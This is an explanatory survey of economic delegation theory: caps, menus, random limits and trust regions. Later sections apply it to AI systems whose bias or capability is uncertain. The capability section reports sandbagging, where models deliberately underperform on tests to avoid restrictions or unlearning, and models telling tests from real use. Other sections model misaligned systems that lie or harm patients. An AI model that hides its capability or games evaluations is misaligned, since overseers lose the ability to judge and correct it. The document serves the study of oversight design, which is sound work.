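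Threshold rules are not always optimal. Suppose a basic machine is worth 6 to the firm and has no extra appeal to the operator. A mid-range machine is worth 2 and has an extra appeal of 4.5. A specialised machine is equally likely to be worth 12 or nothing, and has an extra appeal of 5. The operator chooses the machine with the highest total of value and extra appeal.

| Permitted machines | Expected value to the firm | Threshold rule? |
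|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | Yes |
| Basic and mid-range | 2 | Yes |
| All three | 7 | Yes |
| Basic and specialised | 9 | No |

The best set of permitted machines leaves out the mid-range one. The operator would slightly prefer it to the basic machine, but that choice would be much worse for the firm. The operator would choose the specialised machine only when it is really needed. Any threshold that permits the specialised machine also permits the mid-range one.

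Khodabakhsh and his co-authors prove that if the options' values are independent of each other, the best threshold rule gives the firm at least a third of what the best possible set would, and that this bound cannot be improved. They split the value of the best set into a part on which the two parties' interests agree and a part that comes from keeping the agent away from tempting options. One threshold secures all of the first part and another secures at least half of the second, so the better of the two secures at least a third of the total.

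A third is a weak guarantee, but it applies to the worst case, and in the example the best threshold achieves 78%. The best threshold is also far easier to find than the best set, because with 20 options there are about 20 thresholds to compare and more than a million possible sets.

The guarantee fails if the agent has an outside option of uncertain value that the principal cannot forbid, or if the options' values are correlated. For these cases, Khodabakhsh and colleagues derive weaker bounds that depend on how extreme the values can be or on the probability of the least likely combination of values.

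Even the best set of permitted options may leave the principal with far less than a fully informed principal could achieve. Suppose there are ten options, each worth almost 1 with probability one tenth and otherwise nothing, and the operator prefers higher-numbered options regardless of their value. Whatever the firm permits, the operator picks the highest-numbered one allowed, which is worth about 0.1 on average. A firm that could see the values would get about 0.65. But in Armstrong and Vickers's model the principal can check the selected project, and later work shows that the principal can then secure a fixed fraction of the informed principal's payoff, however many options there are. Being able to check the chosen option can therefore matter more than refining the list.

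### Why the ally principle fails

The ally principle depends on the principal removing options as the agent's bias grows. When there are only a few possible states, the principal often has a better response.

Suppose the right investment is either zero or $10 million, with equal probability. If the manager's bias is no more than $5 million, headquarters can permit only those two amounts and get the right investment every time. If her bias is $6 million, she would choose $10 million even when the right investment was zero, so headquarters should permit $1 million and $11 million instead. When the right investment is zero, she would like $6 million, which is halfway between the two, so she is willing to take the smaller amount. If her bias is $8 million, the best options are $3 million and $13 million.

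The more biased manager still has two options, just as far apart as before. Headquarters needs their midpoint to match what the manager wants in the low state, and raising both options achieves this with the smallest loss. Allowing only one option would mean a fixed budget of $5 million, which is $5 million wrong in either state. That becomes the better choice only when the manager's bias reaches $10 million.

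The same reasoning explains the upward shift that Anesi and Seidmann found with larger finite numbers of states. In the lower states, the agent is indifferent between the action it takes and the next one up. The principal can exploit the gap between the agent's ideal actions in neighbouring states, but this gap vanishes when the states form a continuum. As in the example, the highest permitted action can exceed anything the principal would ever want. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work this way, with a university making a dean offer overly generous terms to good candidates so that she is willing to dismiss weak ones.

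The principle fails in veto bargaining for a different reason. The proposer wants the same action whatever the other side knows, and grants discretion only to avoid a veto.

Suppose the status quo is 0, the proposer wants the action to be as close to 1 as possible, and the other side's ideal lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If the proposer offers only 1, the other side accepts when its ideal is above one half. If the proposer offers everything between 0 and 1, the other side takes its ideal.

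| Other side's likely ideal | Average action if the proposer offers only 1 | Average action with full discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly high (density rises from zero in a straight line) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Mostly low (density falls to zero in a straight line) | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Intermediate options mostly lead to outcomes the proposer likes less in the first case, but in the second they prevent vetoes. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* shows that each of these two offers is the best possible in its case, even if the proposer can also offer lotteries. A more risk-averse proposer should grant more discretion, because a veto is the worst outcome.

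### Several decisions at once

Suppose a manager decides how much to invest in each of two product lines. Demand for the two lines is independent, and she wants to overspend by $2 million on each. If a different manager ran each line, headquarters would do best with a separate $8 million cap on each. Kleiner shows that with a single manager, headquarters can do better by linking the limits, so that she may exceed $8 million on one line if she spends moderately on the other.

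Linking helps because the manager cares about both lines. Having to hold back on the second line discourages her from investing heavily in the first, without any payment. She is more willing to make this trade-off when demand for the first line is high compared with demand for the second. Separate caps make no use of what she knows about relative demand, since what she spends on one line doesn't affect what she may spend on the other.

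The best boundary in Kleiner's example is a smooth curve, which he finds numerically. Each point on the curve is the manager's choice in a group of states, and headquarters would gain nothing on average across those states by moving the point slightly outwards or inwards. This condition extends the rule for a single cap.

Kleiner's conditions assume that the principal may also offer lotteries over actions. This does not affect when an interval is optimal if there is only one decision, but it does if there are several, because a lottery can change what the agent chooses in a narrow group of states, whereas an ordinary option would also attract the agent in neighbouring states.

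## What if the principal does not know how biased or how capable the agent is?

So far, headquarters has known the manager's bias exactly. Suppose it is hiring a new manager and thinks she is equally likely to want $1 million too much or $4 million too much. If it knew which, it would cap her at $9 million in the first case and $6 million in the second. It can't find out by asking her, because a manager with the larger bias would claim to have the smaller one.

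One possible remedy is to offer a choice of limits, designed so that each kind of manager picks the limits meant for her. Economists call this screening. The manager knows her own bias when she chooses, and learns the state of demand later. Screening usually helps a principal who can use payments, but often doesn't help one who can't.

### Does a choice of limits help?

*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that how far to restrict an agent whose bias is unknown depends on how heavily large errors count. In the paper's model, each party's loss is the size of the error raised to some power. A power of 1 makes the loss proportional to the error, and a power of 2 gives the quadratic payoffs of the standard model. The model also assumes that all states are equally likely and that the agent's bias is independent of the state.

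If the power is 2 or more, no menu of limits does better than one cap for everyone, whatever the possible biases and their probabilities. If the power is at least 1 but below 2, and every possible bias is under one half, some menu does better than any single set.

A menu of two ceilings fails because both managers would choose the higher one. Headquarters could add a floor to one option, since a more biased manager minds a floor less, but nobody would choose that option unless it also had the higher ceiling. The more biased manager would then get the higher ceiling, which is the opposite of what headquarters wants. Headquarters does better by setting a single ceiling for both managers, somewhere between the two ceilings.

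Gaps offer a way round this. Suppose errors count in proportion to their size, so that the best single cap for the two possible managers is $7.5 million. Adapting one of Tanner's examples, headquarters could instead offer a choice between:

- anything up to $4 million, or between $6 million and $7.5 million
- anything between $4 million and $7.4 million

The less biased manager takes the first option because she often wants to spend less than $4 million. The more biased manager never does, so the floor doesn't constrain her, and she accepts a slightly lower ceiling to avoid the gap. Headquarters benefits from that lower ceiling. The gap doesn't increase headquarters' loss, because the less biased manager's smaller errors below the gap offset her larger errors above it. The benefit is small, about 0.4% of the loss.

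With quadratic payoffs, the larger errors no longer cancel out, and a gap lowers headquarters' payoff by as much as the manager's. Suppose headquarters fills in the gap and lowers the ceiling until the less biased manager is as satisfied as before. Headquarters gains as much as that manager from filling the gap but loses less from the lower ceiling, so it is better off overall. The more biased manager finds the new option less attractive than before, so she still doesn't switch to it. Headquarters can repeat this for every gap until only intervals are left, and one common cap does better than any menu of intervals.

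Where a menu does help, the less biased agent chooses the more extreme options. Tanner imagines a legislature that offers a committee two sets of guidelines for drafting a bill. A moderate committee might pick the guidelines that allow only a weak bill or a strong one, because it could want either. A more ideological committee would accept a narrower range that leaves out the weak bills it would never write.

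Payments change the result even with quadratic payoffs. In Tanner's example, where the agent is either unbiased or biased, the principal can charge the biased type for a looser limit. In a broad range of cases, this is better for the principal than treating both types alike.

### How uncertainty changes the cap

Bergemann and colleagues work out the best common cap for an AI system whose bias the user does not know. If the bias has mean m and variance s², and payoffs are quadratic, the best cap is

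1 − √(m² + s²).

When the bias b is known, raising a cap c slightly brings gains at the rate (1 − c)² and harm at the rate b². A principal who is unsure of the bias replaces b² with its average, m² + s², where m is the mean of the bias and s² is its variance. The best cap makes the two rates equal. If s² is zero, the best cap is the familiar 1 − m.

For the new manager, the average bias is $2.5 million and the standard deviation is $1.5 million, so the best cap is about $7.1 million. If headquarters knew that her bias was $2.5 million, it would allow her $7.5 million. Uncertainty lowers the cap because the harm from loosening it grows with the square of the bias, so the possibility that she is more biased than average raises the expected harm by more than the possibility that she is less biased reduces it.

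The square of the average bias and the variance of the bias therefore have the same effect on the cap. Headquarters should set the same $7.5 million cap for a manager whose bias is certainly $2.5 million and for one whose bias is equally likely to be $0.5 million or $3.5 million. The second manager has a lower average bias, but the uncertainty about her bias offsets the difference.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permitted sets does better than this cap. They replace each set on the menu with a cap that the agent choosing it would like equally well, which never hurts the principal. For each type of agent to prefer its own set to the others, the matching caps must be higher for more biased agents. The principal wants lower caps for more biased agents, so it gains by giving every agent the same cap, somewhere in between.

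The formula holds only if every possible bias is below the resulting cap. An agent with a larger bias would spend up to the cap in every state, so any further bias would not affect its spending. Suppose an AI system is probably unbiased, but with probability p it wants to spend as much as possible whatever the state. Tanner's result still applies, so one cap is best, and balancing gain and harm as before gives a cap of 1/(1 + √p). The cap is $9.1 million if the chance of complete misalignment is 1%, and $7.6 million if it is 10%.

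A small chance of serious misalignment thus justifies a noticeable restriction, but it need not rule out using the system. If that chance is 1%, the user's loss is about 0.003 under the best cap and 0.083 when deciding alone. This calculation requires a probability, and a principal without one has to set its limits for the largest bias it considers possible, as He and colleagues show.

### Is it better to reduce the bias or to know it?

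A developer can try to make an AI system less biased on average or become more certain about what its bias is. Bergemann and colleagues call the second aim interpretability and measure it by the variance of the bias, s², where a smaller variance means greater interpretability. With full discretion, the loss is m² + s², where m is the average bias. The two aims are then independent, because removing a given amount of variance reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the average bias.

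Under the best cap, each aim raises the value of the other. The table shows the loss for two levels of average bias. In the uncertain case, the bias is equally likely to be $2 million above its average or $2 million below it.

| Average bias | Loss if the bias is uncertain | Loss if the bias is certain to equal its average |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| $2 million | 0.044 | 0.029 |

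Removing the uncertainty saves about five times as much when the average bias is $2 million as when it is $3 million. A system with a smaller average bias gets more discretion, so unexpected bias can do more damage. Greater certainty makes that discretion safer to grant.

The cap also affects which training method a developer should prefer. Bergemann and colleagues consider methods that reduce the average bias but leave more doubt about the bias of the finished system. In their numerical example, a developer who plans to give the system full discretion would choose an average bias of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11, while one who plans to use the best cap would choose 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The developer using the cap can tolerate more uncertainty because the cap limits the damage if the system turns out to be very biased.

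For a system with a large average bias, more uncertainty about the bias can reduce the loss. If the bias is known to be $4 million, the loss under the best cap is 0.075. If it is equally likely to be $3 million or $5 million, the loss is 0.073, because the less biased version uses its freedom well and the cap limits the harm from the more biased one.

This odd result arises because the model treats better knowledge as a switch from a training method with unpredictable results to one that reliably produces the average. Interpretability research often aims instead to find out the bias of an existing system. A principal who knew each system's bias could set a different cap for each one, and on average would never do worse than without that knowledge.

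Knowledge of this second kind is worth more when alignment is worse. With quadratic payoffs and no bias above one half, learning the exact bias before setting the cap reduces the expected loss by

(2/3)(average of b³ − (m² + s²)^(3/2)).

In the uncertain cases in the table, this is about 0.011 when the average bias is $3 million and 0.006 when it is $2 million. So the conclusion that alignment and knowledge reinforce each other applies to making the results of training more predictable, but not to a reliable test for bias, which would be most useful for the systems users have most reason to distrust.

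### Capability that an AI system can hide

Developers often test an AI system before deciding what to let it do. A system that knows this may have a reason to perform badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues treat sandbagging as a problem of incentives. In their model, a system can pass itself off as less capable than it is, but it cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks.

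A system's capability c is the highest action it can take, and its bias depends on its capability in a way the developer knows. The developer announces a cap on the system's actions for each test score. A system will reveal its full capability only if a higher score never brings a tighter cap, because otherwise it could deliberately fail some tests to get more freedom.

Suppose a company buys an AI system to manage its spending on computing capacity. The system is equally likely to be weak, able to handle purchases of up to $8 million, or strong, able to handle up to $10 million. One type has a bias of $1 million and the other a bias of $4 million. Without a test, the best common cap is $7.1 million, the same as for the new manager, and the loss is 0.047.

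| | Bias falls with capability | Bias rises with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Weak system's bias | $4 million | $1 million |
| Strong system's bias | $1 million | $4 million |
| Ideal limits if the company knew the type | $6 million (weak), $9 million (strong) | $8 million (weak), $6 million (strong) |
| Best limits with a test | $6 million (weak), $9 million (strong) | $7.1 million for both |
| Loss with a test | 0.042 | 0.047 |

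If bias falls with capability, the company can set each limit as if it knew the system's bias and capability. A strong system gets a looser limit by doing its best on a capability test, which a weak system can't pass even though it would like the same limit. Because the stronger system is also less biased, the test measures alignment as well as capability.

If bias rises with capability, the company would like to give the strong system a tighter cap than the weak one, but the strong system would then imitate the weak one. The company can prevent this only by making the strong system's cap at least as loose as the weak one's. The best way to do that is to give both the same cap, so the company gains nothing from the test.

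Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. They also consider the case where bias rises and then falls as capability increases, so that systems of middling capability are the most biased. In that case, the developer should give a single cap to a range of systems around the middle and a looser cap to the most capable systems, because those can prove that they are past the most biased range.

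The model is relevant to the safety policies that Bergemann and colleagues quote from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which require stronger safeguards as measured capability rises. If those safeguards restrict what a system may do, a system that would benefit from the lost freedom has a reason to score badly. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which AI models underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to unlearning, which is training that removes an ability. This can happen even if the system doesn't plan it, because if developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving, those that misbehave only when nobody is checking are more likely to remain.

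Whether more capable systems are more or less biased therefore matters a great deal, but the model takes the answer as given. It also assumes that the developer can only adjust a cap. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a cap is not always the best permitted set in this setting, though it comes close in simulations.

Testing can also achieve more if the AI system cannot tell a test from real work. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal who can neither restrict an AI system's options nor punish it, but can run simulated tasks and hide which task is real. A misaligned system must either behave well throughout or risk revealing its misalignment in a test. With enough tests, the principal can screen out misaligned systems, or make them behave well, as reliably as it likes.

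How much this helps depends on how well the disguise works. Bergemann and colleagues report evidence that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance, and that Anthropic's Opus 5 can do so when asked.

A developer may also adjust permissions after deployment. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the model of Bergemann and colleagues to this case, where the prospect of future permissions rewards present behaviour.

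### Which decisions to hand over

A principal who is unsure about an agent can also delegate only some kinds of decision. Herrmann and colleagues found that a principal should delegate all decisions only if the agent is near-perfectly aligned.

Suppose the principal could learn exactly what the agent believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, she should be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent would then share all her preferences between possible acts. If she would prefer one act to another and the agent would not, she would do better to make at least one of the decisions affected by that disagreement herself. Delegating every decision also requires her to consider one event at least as likely as another whenever she learns that the agent considers it more likely.

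For a narrow class of decisions, the principal can accept an agent she would often disagree with. In one example, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Someone will offer her a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her adviser, who shares her goals, will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She believes that he is far too cautious and that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%.

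She does at least as well by letting him decide, whatever the price. At 55 cents, she would refuse the bet on her own, while he accepts it only when it is going to rain. But at 90 cents, he would refuse even if he concluded that the chance was 60%, while she would gladly take the bet if she heard his forecast. She can therefore be right to delegate all these bets even if she disagrees with him about some of them.

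Herrmann and colleagues propose a scoring rule for cases where the principal does not know which decisions will arise. It adds up what each party would lose by accepting bad gambles and refusing good ones, weighted by how likely each gamble is. If both would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's expected loss is lower than the principal's own, which is equivalent to comparing expected payoffs.

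Better information does not always compensate for misalignment. Suppose a box contains a loss of $5, a gain of $3 or a gain of $8, all equally likely. Deciding alone, the principal would open it and make $2 on average. An expert can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding, but he is equally likely to overvalue every outcome by $4 or undervalue every outcome by $3. Delegating to him would earn her about $1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

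In another example, the box contains a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. The principal would never open it, because she would lose $12.50 on average. An expert who can rule out one wrong amount, but is much more averse to risk than she is, would earn her about $23 per box. She should therefore hire him for any fee below that. (Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and still recommend hiring him, but they deduct the fee from the payoffs when scoring his choices and not when scoring hers. In expected money, $50 is too much.)

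An agent may also bring better opportunities. Suppose the principal can reach only three boxes, worth $2, $0 and −$1.67 on average. She makes about $0.67 per box by opening only the worthwhile ones. An agent with the same information and goals, who can also reach two boxes worth $2.50 and $5, makes $1.90 per box. She gains from hiring him if she pays him less than $1.23 per box.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a principal could benefit from delegating to an agent that deliberately chose the worst option for her, if the agent's worst option were still better for her than the best one she could choose herself. Greater reach can just as easily make delegation worse, since it may give a misaligned agent access to harmful options the principal never had.

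When decisions are frequent and the stakes are low, the principal can learn by trial and error whether an agent is worth using. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice. They note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because a single bad decision may do too much harm.

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who knows how often a treatment helps in each group of patients, but not whether an AI system that selects patients is aligned. The designer can fix the share of each group that gets treatment and can restrict the information the system sees. A designer who gives enough weight to the worst case should use the system only for groups in which the treatment helps about half the patients. If the treatment helps 90% of a group, the designer can treat everyone and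 the system can add little, but if it helps half, the designer's own knowledge is almost useless for deciding whom to treat.

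## Which limits hold up in the worst case?

Every limit so far depends on the probabilities of either the states or the agent's possible biases. A firm entering a new market may have no sound basis for estimating them. It can instead apply a worst-case criterion, choosing the limit that does best in the least favourable circumstances. As He and colleagues point out, a principal who does this need not expect the worst to happen. She gets a guarantee that holds whatever the true probabilities are. Jia adds that one rule often has to serve many divisions or regions with different conditions.

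When the principal plans for the worst case, the best limit on the agent depends on what she is unsure of, and it is sometimes looser than the one she would set if she knew more.

### Knowing nothing about the state

Suppose headquarters knows only that the right investment lies somewhere between nothing and $10 million. The worst probability distribution then makes the most damaging state certain, so headquarters only has to look at the largest loss each delegation set can produce. This loss, called regret, is the shortfall from what headquarters could have achieved with full information.

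The smallest worst-case loss that any fixed delegation set can achieve is min{b², 1/4}. There are two cases:

- If the manager takes the same action in every state, headquarters does best to make that action $5 million. This is $5 million wrong at either extreme, for a loss of 1/4.
- If her action varies with the state, there is always some state in which she overspends by at least her full bias, so the worst loss is at least b².

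Full discretion is therefore best if her bias is below $5 million, and a fixed budget is best if it is above. A cap no longer improves on full discretion. For the manager with a $2 million bias, the $8 million cap has a worst loss of 0.04, because she overspends by $2 million when demand is low and underspends by $2 million when the right figure is $10 million. Full discretion has the same worst loss, and a tighter cap has a larger one.

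Headquarters can improve on this by choosing the delegation set at random. In an example from He and colleagues, the manager wants to spend $5 million too much, so no fixed set brings the worst loss below 0.25. Headquarters permits only $2.5 million with probability one third, and anything from $5 million to $10 million with probability two thirds.

| Right investment | Loss if only $2.5 million is permitted | Loss if $5–10 million is permitted | Average loss |
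|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| $5 million | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| $10 million | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The average loss is lower in every other state, so the worst loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16. Mixing the two sets spreads the loss more evenly because the first does badly only when demand is high, while the second does badly when demand is low or moderate.

### A default, a gap and a random range

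The best random rule reduces the worst loss in this example to about 0.166. Under this rule, headquarters always permits a default investment of $4.08 million and never permits anything between that and $5.92 million. In some draws it also permits a range of larger amounts, whose floor and ceiling vary from draw to draw.

He and colleagues derive the rule using the fact that, with quadratic payoffs, only the average investment μ and its variance τ matter in each state. Both parties dislike variance, so a manager who faces low demand has less reason to pretend that demand is high if higher investment comes with more variance. Variance thus partly substitutes for a fee, although it also lowers headquarters' payoff.

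1. For the manager to respond honestly, τ must rise with the state at the rate 2(θ + b − μ)μ′, where μ′ is the rate at which the average investment rises.
2. Headquarters' loss is (μ − θ)² + τ. Its rate of change is therefore 2bμ′ − 2(μ − θ).
3. In state 1 − b the manager already wants $10 million, the most that headquarters could ever want. Letting investment rise further would only serve her bias, so above this point μ stays at 1 − b/2, halfway between 1 − b and 1.
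4. Below it, the best rule keeps the loss equal in all states, which requires μ′ = (μ − θ)/b. Working backwards from 1 − b gives the average investment in the lowest state:

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).

In the lowest state, the manager gets the default, a₀, for certain, because randomness would add to the loss without deterring any exaggeration. The worst loss is a₀². The gap is needed to keep the manager at the default. Even when the right investment is nothing, she wants $5 million and would prefer anything between $4.08 million and $5.92 million to the default if headquarters allowed it.

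| Bias | Worst loss under the best fixed set | Worst loss under the best random rule | Default | Width of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.040 | 0.039 | $1.98 million | $0.04 million |
| $3 million | 0.090 | 0.081 | $2.85 million | $0.29 million |
| $4 million | 0.160 | 0.126 | $3.55 million | $0.89 million |
| $5 million | 0.250 | 0.166 | $4.08 million | $1.84 million |
| $8 million | 0.250 | 0.239 | $4.88 million | $6.23 million |

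Randomising barely helps with the manager whose bias is $2 million. It helps most when the bias is around $5 million, where the choice between full discretion and a fixed budget is closest. It also lets headquarters get some value from agents whose bias is above $5 million, who were worthless when all states were equally likely. The worst-case probabilities put a lot of weight on the two extreme states, and even a very biased manager can help headquarters tell those apart.

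The same rule can work as an approval process. Headquarters draws a floor and announces it before the manager applies. She then either keeps the default or applies for the larger range, and a lottery decides whether she gets it. If she didn't know the floor, she would judge an average of many possible ranges and would choose differently. He and colleagues liken this to firms that keep spending at a routine level until a project clears a hurdle and then spend much more. The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence because those firms do not use a lottery.

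The guarantee also requires the draw to be unrelated to the state. It would fail if a manager could hold back her most inflated projects until a generous range was drawn.

If the bias varies with the state, the best rule can involve randomness even where the two parties agree. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, consider agents who respond too little to the state, like the cautious manager, who agrees with headquarters only when the right investment is $5 million. If a report of middling demand guaranteed $5 million, she would find it too attractive when demand was really high or low. The best rule therefore attaches the most randomness to middling reports, including the one on which both parties agree exactly. For a manager who overreacts to demand, the best rule instead gives her what she wants near the point of agreement and uses randomness to restrain her further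 out.

### Knowing the average state

Headquarters may know from experience elsewhere what the right investment is on average, but not how individual cases vary around that average. Jia finds that the best rule in this situation is a random cap. Headquarters draws a cap at random, tells the manager what it is, and lets her spend anything up to that level.

On the scale used here, with an average state m that is at least as large as the bias, the cap always lies between m and 1. Half the time it is exactly 1. The probability that it is no higher than some lower level c is ½e^(−(1−c)/b), and the worst average loss is

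b²(1 − e^(−(1−m)/b)).

Suppose the manager's bias is $2 million and the right investment averages $5 million. The cap is $10 million half the time, $5 million about 4% of the time, and somewhere in between otherwise. It averages about $9.1 million, above the $8 million cap that is best when all states are equally likely. The worst loss is 0.037, compared with 0.040 for the best fixed cap.

Randomising the cap helps more when the average is higher. If the average is $7 million, the best fixed cap is $8.5 million, with a worst-case loss of 0.0375. The random cap reduces that loss to 0.031.

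If headquarters knows the average, it no longer needs the default and the gap, because the probability can't all fall on low states. If the average is $5 million, any chance of a very low state has to come with some chance of a high one. Headquarters can therefore let the manager overspend by her full $2 million whenever the right figure is below $3 million. Jia also links the two problems by showing that, if headquarters does not know the average, the least favourable average it could face equals He and colleagues' default, a₀. If the average is below the bias, headquarters needs a lottery over the final investment as well as a random cap.

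A random cap helps the principal only by protecting against not knowing the distribution. A principal who knew it could always find a fixed cap that did at least as well. Jia concedes that setting legal caps by lottery is uncommon, though banks have randomised credit limits in large field experiments.

### Not knowing how the agent will respond to a limit

He and colleagues' gap works only because headquarters knows that the manager will choose whichever permitted amount is closest to what she wants. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025), in *Robust Delegation*, drop this assumption. Their principal knows how likely each state is and which action the agent would like best, but not what the agent will settle for if that action is off limits. She judges each delegation set by the least favourable response. (Alex Frankel had earlier applied worst-case reasoning to an agent's preferences across many decisions,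 where it leads to quotas and budgets.)

Under these conditions, filling a gap in the permitted range never makes the worst case worse for headquarters. Suppose headquarters forbids everything between $5 million and $7 million, and the manager wants to spend $6 million. She might choose either $5 million or $7 million, so headquarters has to allow for the worse of the two. If headquarters permits the amounts in between, she spends $6 million. Because $6 million lies between the two amounts, it cannot be worse for headquarters than both, whatever the right investment is.

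The cautious manager's case shows how much a gap between permitted amounts can increase the loss. Permitting her only $2.5 million or $7.5 million reduced headquarters' loss from 0.047 to 0.021, but this assumed she would pick the nearer amount. If she might pick either, the worst loss is 0.271.

When there is a single number to decide, some interval is always best, and it is the one headquarters would choose in the standard model if it considered only intervals. The $8 million cap stays the same, because a manager who wants more than the cap will choose the cap. McGovern and colleagues note that sets without gaps remain best among fixed sets when the principal also knows nothing about how likely each state is. Simple limits are therefore reasonable when the agent's trade-offs are unclear, since an elaborate set gives the agent more ways to respond badly.

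The same uncertainty can justify more discretion when the action has more than one dimension. Suppose an action is a change to two budgets, represented by a point in a circle of radius 1. The agent wants to move from the center to the point θ. The principal wants to move only a fraction λ of the way there, and she considers limiting the agent to a smaller circle of radius r.

If the agent always picks the nearest permitted point, the best limit is fairly tight. When θ is equally likely to be at any distance from the centre, the best radius is λ/(2 − λ), or about 0.43 if λ is 0.6. But an agent that cannot reach θ might also move sideways along the edge of the circle. In the worst case, the principal's squared error is

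λ²|θ|² + (1 − 2λ)r²,

where |θ| is the distance of θ from the centre. If λ is above one half, this error falls as the circle grows, so the principal should set no limit at all. If λ is below one half, she should allow no movement. Compared with a principal who knows how the agent makes trade-offs, one who does not should therefore raise the radius from 0.43 to 1 if λ is 0.6, and cut it from 0.25 to zero if λ is 0.4.

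Full discretion in this example includes points further out than the principal would ever choose. The discussion paper version by Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) generalizes this conclusion and adds a form of the ally principle. If the agent's interests match the principal's on enough aspects of a decision, the principal should leave all of it unrestricted, including the aspects on which they disagree. Limiting a disputed aspect might lead the agent to distort the agreed ones. With squared errors and equally likely states, a ratio of more than twelve agreed aspects to each disputed one is enough.

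Payments do not help in this setting. In the worst case the agent cares only about the money, and chooses whatever pays most.

### Friend or foe

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI system that selects patients may be misaligned. Each treatment is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it does harm. An aligned system maximizes the total, while a misaligned one minimizes it. The designer assigns no probability to either type, but puts a weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best.

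Suppose first that the designer sets only a quota, the number of patients to treat in a group. Take a group of 18 patients, of whom 8 would benefit from treatment (+1 each) and 10 would be harmed (−1 each). Without the system, the best policy is to treat nobody, because most would be harmed. With a quota of 8, an aligned system treats the 8 who would benefit, for a total of +8, and a misaligned one treats 8 of the 10 who would be harmed, for −8. With a quota of 4, the totals would be +4 for the aligned system and −4 for the misaligned one.

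Each unit of improvement in the best case therefore makes the worst case one unit worse. Quotas do limit the damage, since a misaligned system that could choose how many patients to treat would treat all 10 it could harm. But they can't improve this one-for-one trade-off, so a designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should not use the system.

Limiting the system's data makes the trade more favourable. Suppose the designer supplies only data that can never identify a patient whose chance of benefiting is below one third, and sets a quota of 3. In the best case, the system treats 3 patients who are sure to benefit, for a total of +3. In the worst case, it treats 3 patients of whom only one benefits, for a total of −1. The designer therefore stands to gain three units for each unit at risk. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this is the best design for the group,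 although an unrestricted system would not be worth using.

The designer deliberately withholds only one kind of information. Where treatment usually fails, the system may learn who is certain to benefit but not who is certain to be harmed, because a misaligned system could only misuse that information. Where treatment usually works, the useful information is who should not be treated, so the system may learn who is certain to be harmed but not who is certain to benefit.

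This protection explains why a cautious designer uses the system only where the treatment helps about half the patients. The designer can't keep every patient's chance of success above the group's average, so in a group where treatment helps one in ten, a misaligned system can always find patients whose chance is at most one in ten. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate the ordering with three age groups. In their model, the designer should stop relying on the system in a group once the weight on the worst case reaches the level in the last column.

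| Age group | Share who benefit | Weight on the worst case at which to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

A designer who becomes more cautious therefore gives up the system first for the oldest patients and last for the youngest.

The practical difficulty is limiting the data. The designer has to know that no combination of inputs reveals more than it should, and an AI system may find patterns that the designer has not noticed. But if the designer misjudges the limit slightly, the guarantee weakens only slightly. In the example, if the data could identify patients with a 30% chance of benefiting instead of a one-in-three chance, the worst total would be −1.2 instead of −1.

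### Trust regions

A person can also keep the decision and use an AI system only for advice. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that the adviser is truthful with a known probability and otherwise says whatever will do the most damage. They show that the best policy always has a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that the user takes at face value. If a report falls outside it, the user acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on the region's boundary.

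Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the adviser knows which. If α is 0.8 and a misaligned adviser always lies, a report that the statement is certainly true should leave the user 80% confident. The trust region then runs from 20% to 80%.

When an adviser has imperfect information, its honest reports vary in confidence. The user can then accept moderate reports in full, because a misaligned adviser would instead push the user as far as the policy allows. Extreme reports could come from an aligned or a misaligned adviser, so the user discounts them. This resembles a cap and a floor on how far advice can move a decision. Unlike in most delegation models, the user need not commit to this policy in advance, because it is also the best response to what a misaligned adviser would do.

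With only two states, the user should ignore the adviser if α is one half or less, since a misaligned adviser can lie often enough to make every report worthless. With more states, advice can be worth following at a much lower α. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of ten components, and the user has time to check one. Following an adviser that is honest 20% of the time doubles her chance of finding the fault, from 10% to 20%, even if it names a wrong component the rest of the time. In choices between two actions, such as accepting or rejecting an application, a user with no information of her own usually does best to trust the adviser completely or not at all.

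Dworczak and Smolin interpret the weight on the best case as the probability that the system is aligned. On that reading, Fudenberg and Liang's designer has the same threshold, one half, when the system's information is unrestricted. Restricting the information lowers the threshold, to as little as 10% for the youngest group. That figure is optimistic because Fudenberg and Liang's best case also assumes that the data are as useful as the limits allow.

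### What caution costs

Caution about the state of the world loosens the cap in Jia's model, while caution about a hostile AI system leads to tighter control, because the worst outcome has a different source in each case. A cap can do serious damage when demand is high, and a limit in one direction can push an agent in another. A worst-case criterion gives full weight to that damage, so it may favour more discretion. It favours less discretion if the greatest danger is that the agent will use its freedom against the principal.

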